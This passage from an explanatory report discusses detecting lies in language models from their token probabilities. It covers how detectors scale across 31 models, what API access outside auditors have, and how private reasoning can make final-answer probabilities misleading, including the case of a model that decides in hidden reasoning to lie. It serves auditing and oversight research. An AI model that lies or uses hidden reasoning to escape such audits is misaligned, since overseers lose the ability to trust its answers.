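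Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors identified prompted lies more accurately in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The study didn't test whether this holds for trained lies, which are closer to the case that most worries overseers.

### What outside auditors can measure

An auditor can compute the probability of any text under a model whose weights are public, and most of the experiments described here used such models. A company that offers a model only as an online service decides which probabilities to return. It may return them for tokens the model has just written but not for text the auditor supplies.

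Wataoka and colleagues ran into this limit with GPT-4. They used its probabilities for the verdicts "A" and "B" but couldn't obtain its perplexity for the replies it was comparing. In 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails could likewise record token probabilities for replies that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat had written themselves. Companies can change this access when they release a new model, so current access may differ.

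An auditor's access to the model determines which methods they can use. Comparing a claim's probability under "true" and "false" prefixes requires the probabilities the model assigns to text the auditor supplies. Computing the probability of a greedy answer requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Stated belief and semantic entropy estimated from vote shares require no token probabilities.

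Even when a service returns token probabilities, hidden reasoning can make them misleading. Suppose a model reasons privately before naming the capital of Australia. In 60% of its attempts, it settles on Canberra and then gives the word "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. The overall probability that it answers "Canberra" is about 0.59, but an auditor who sees only the final reply would read it as 0.99. If the model had decided during its reasoning to lie and say "Sydney", the final reply could show 0.99 for "Sydney" too.
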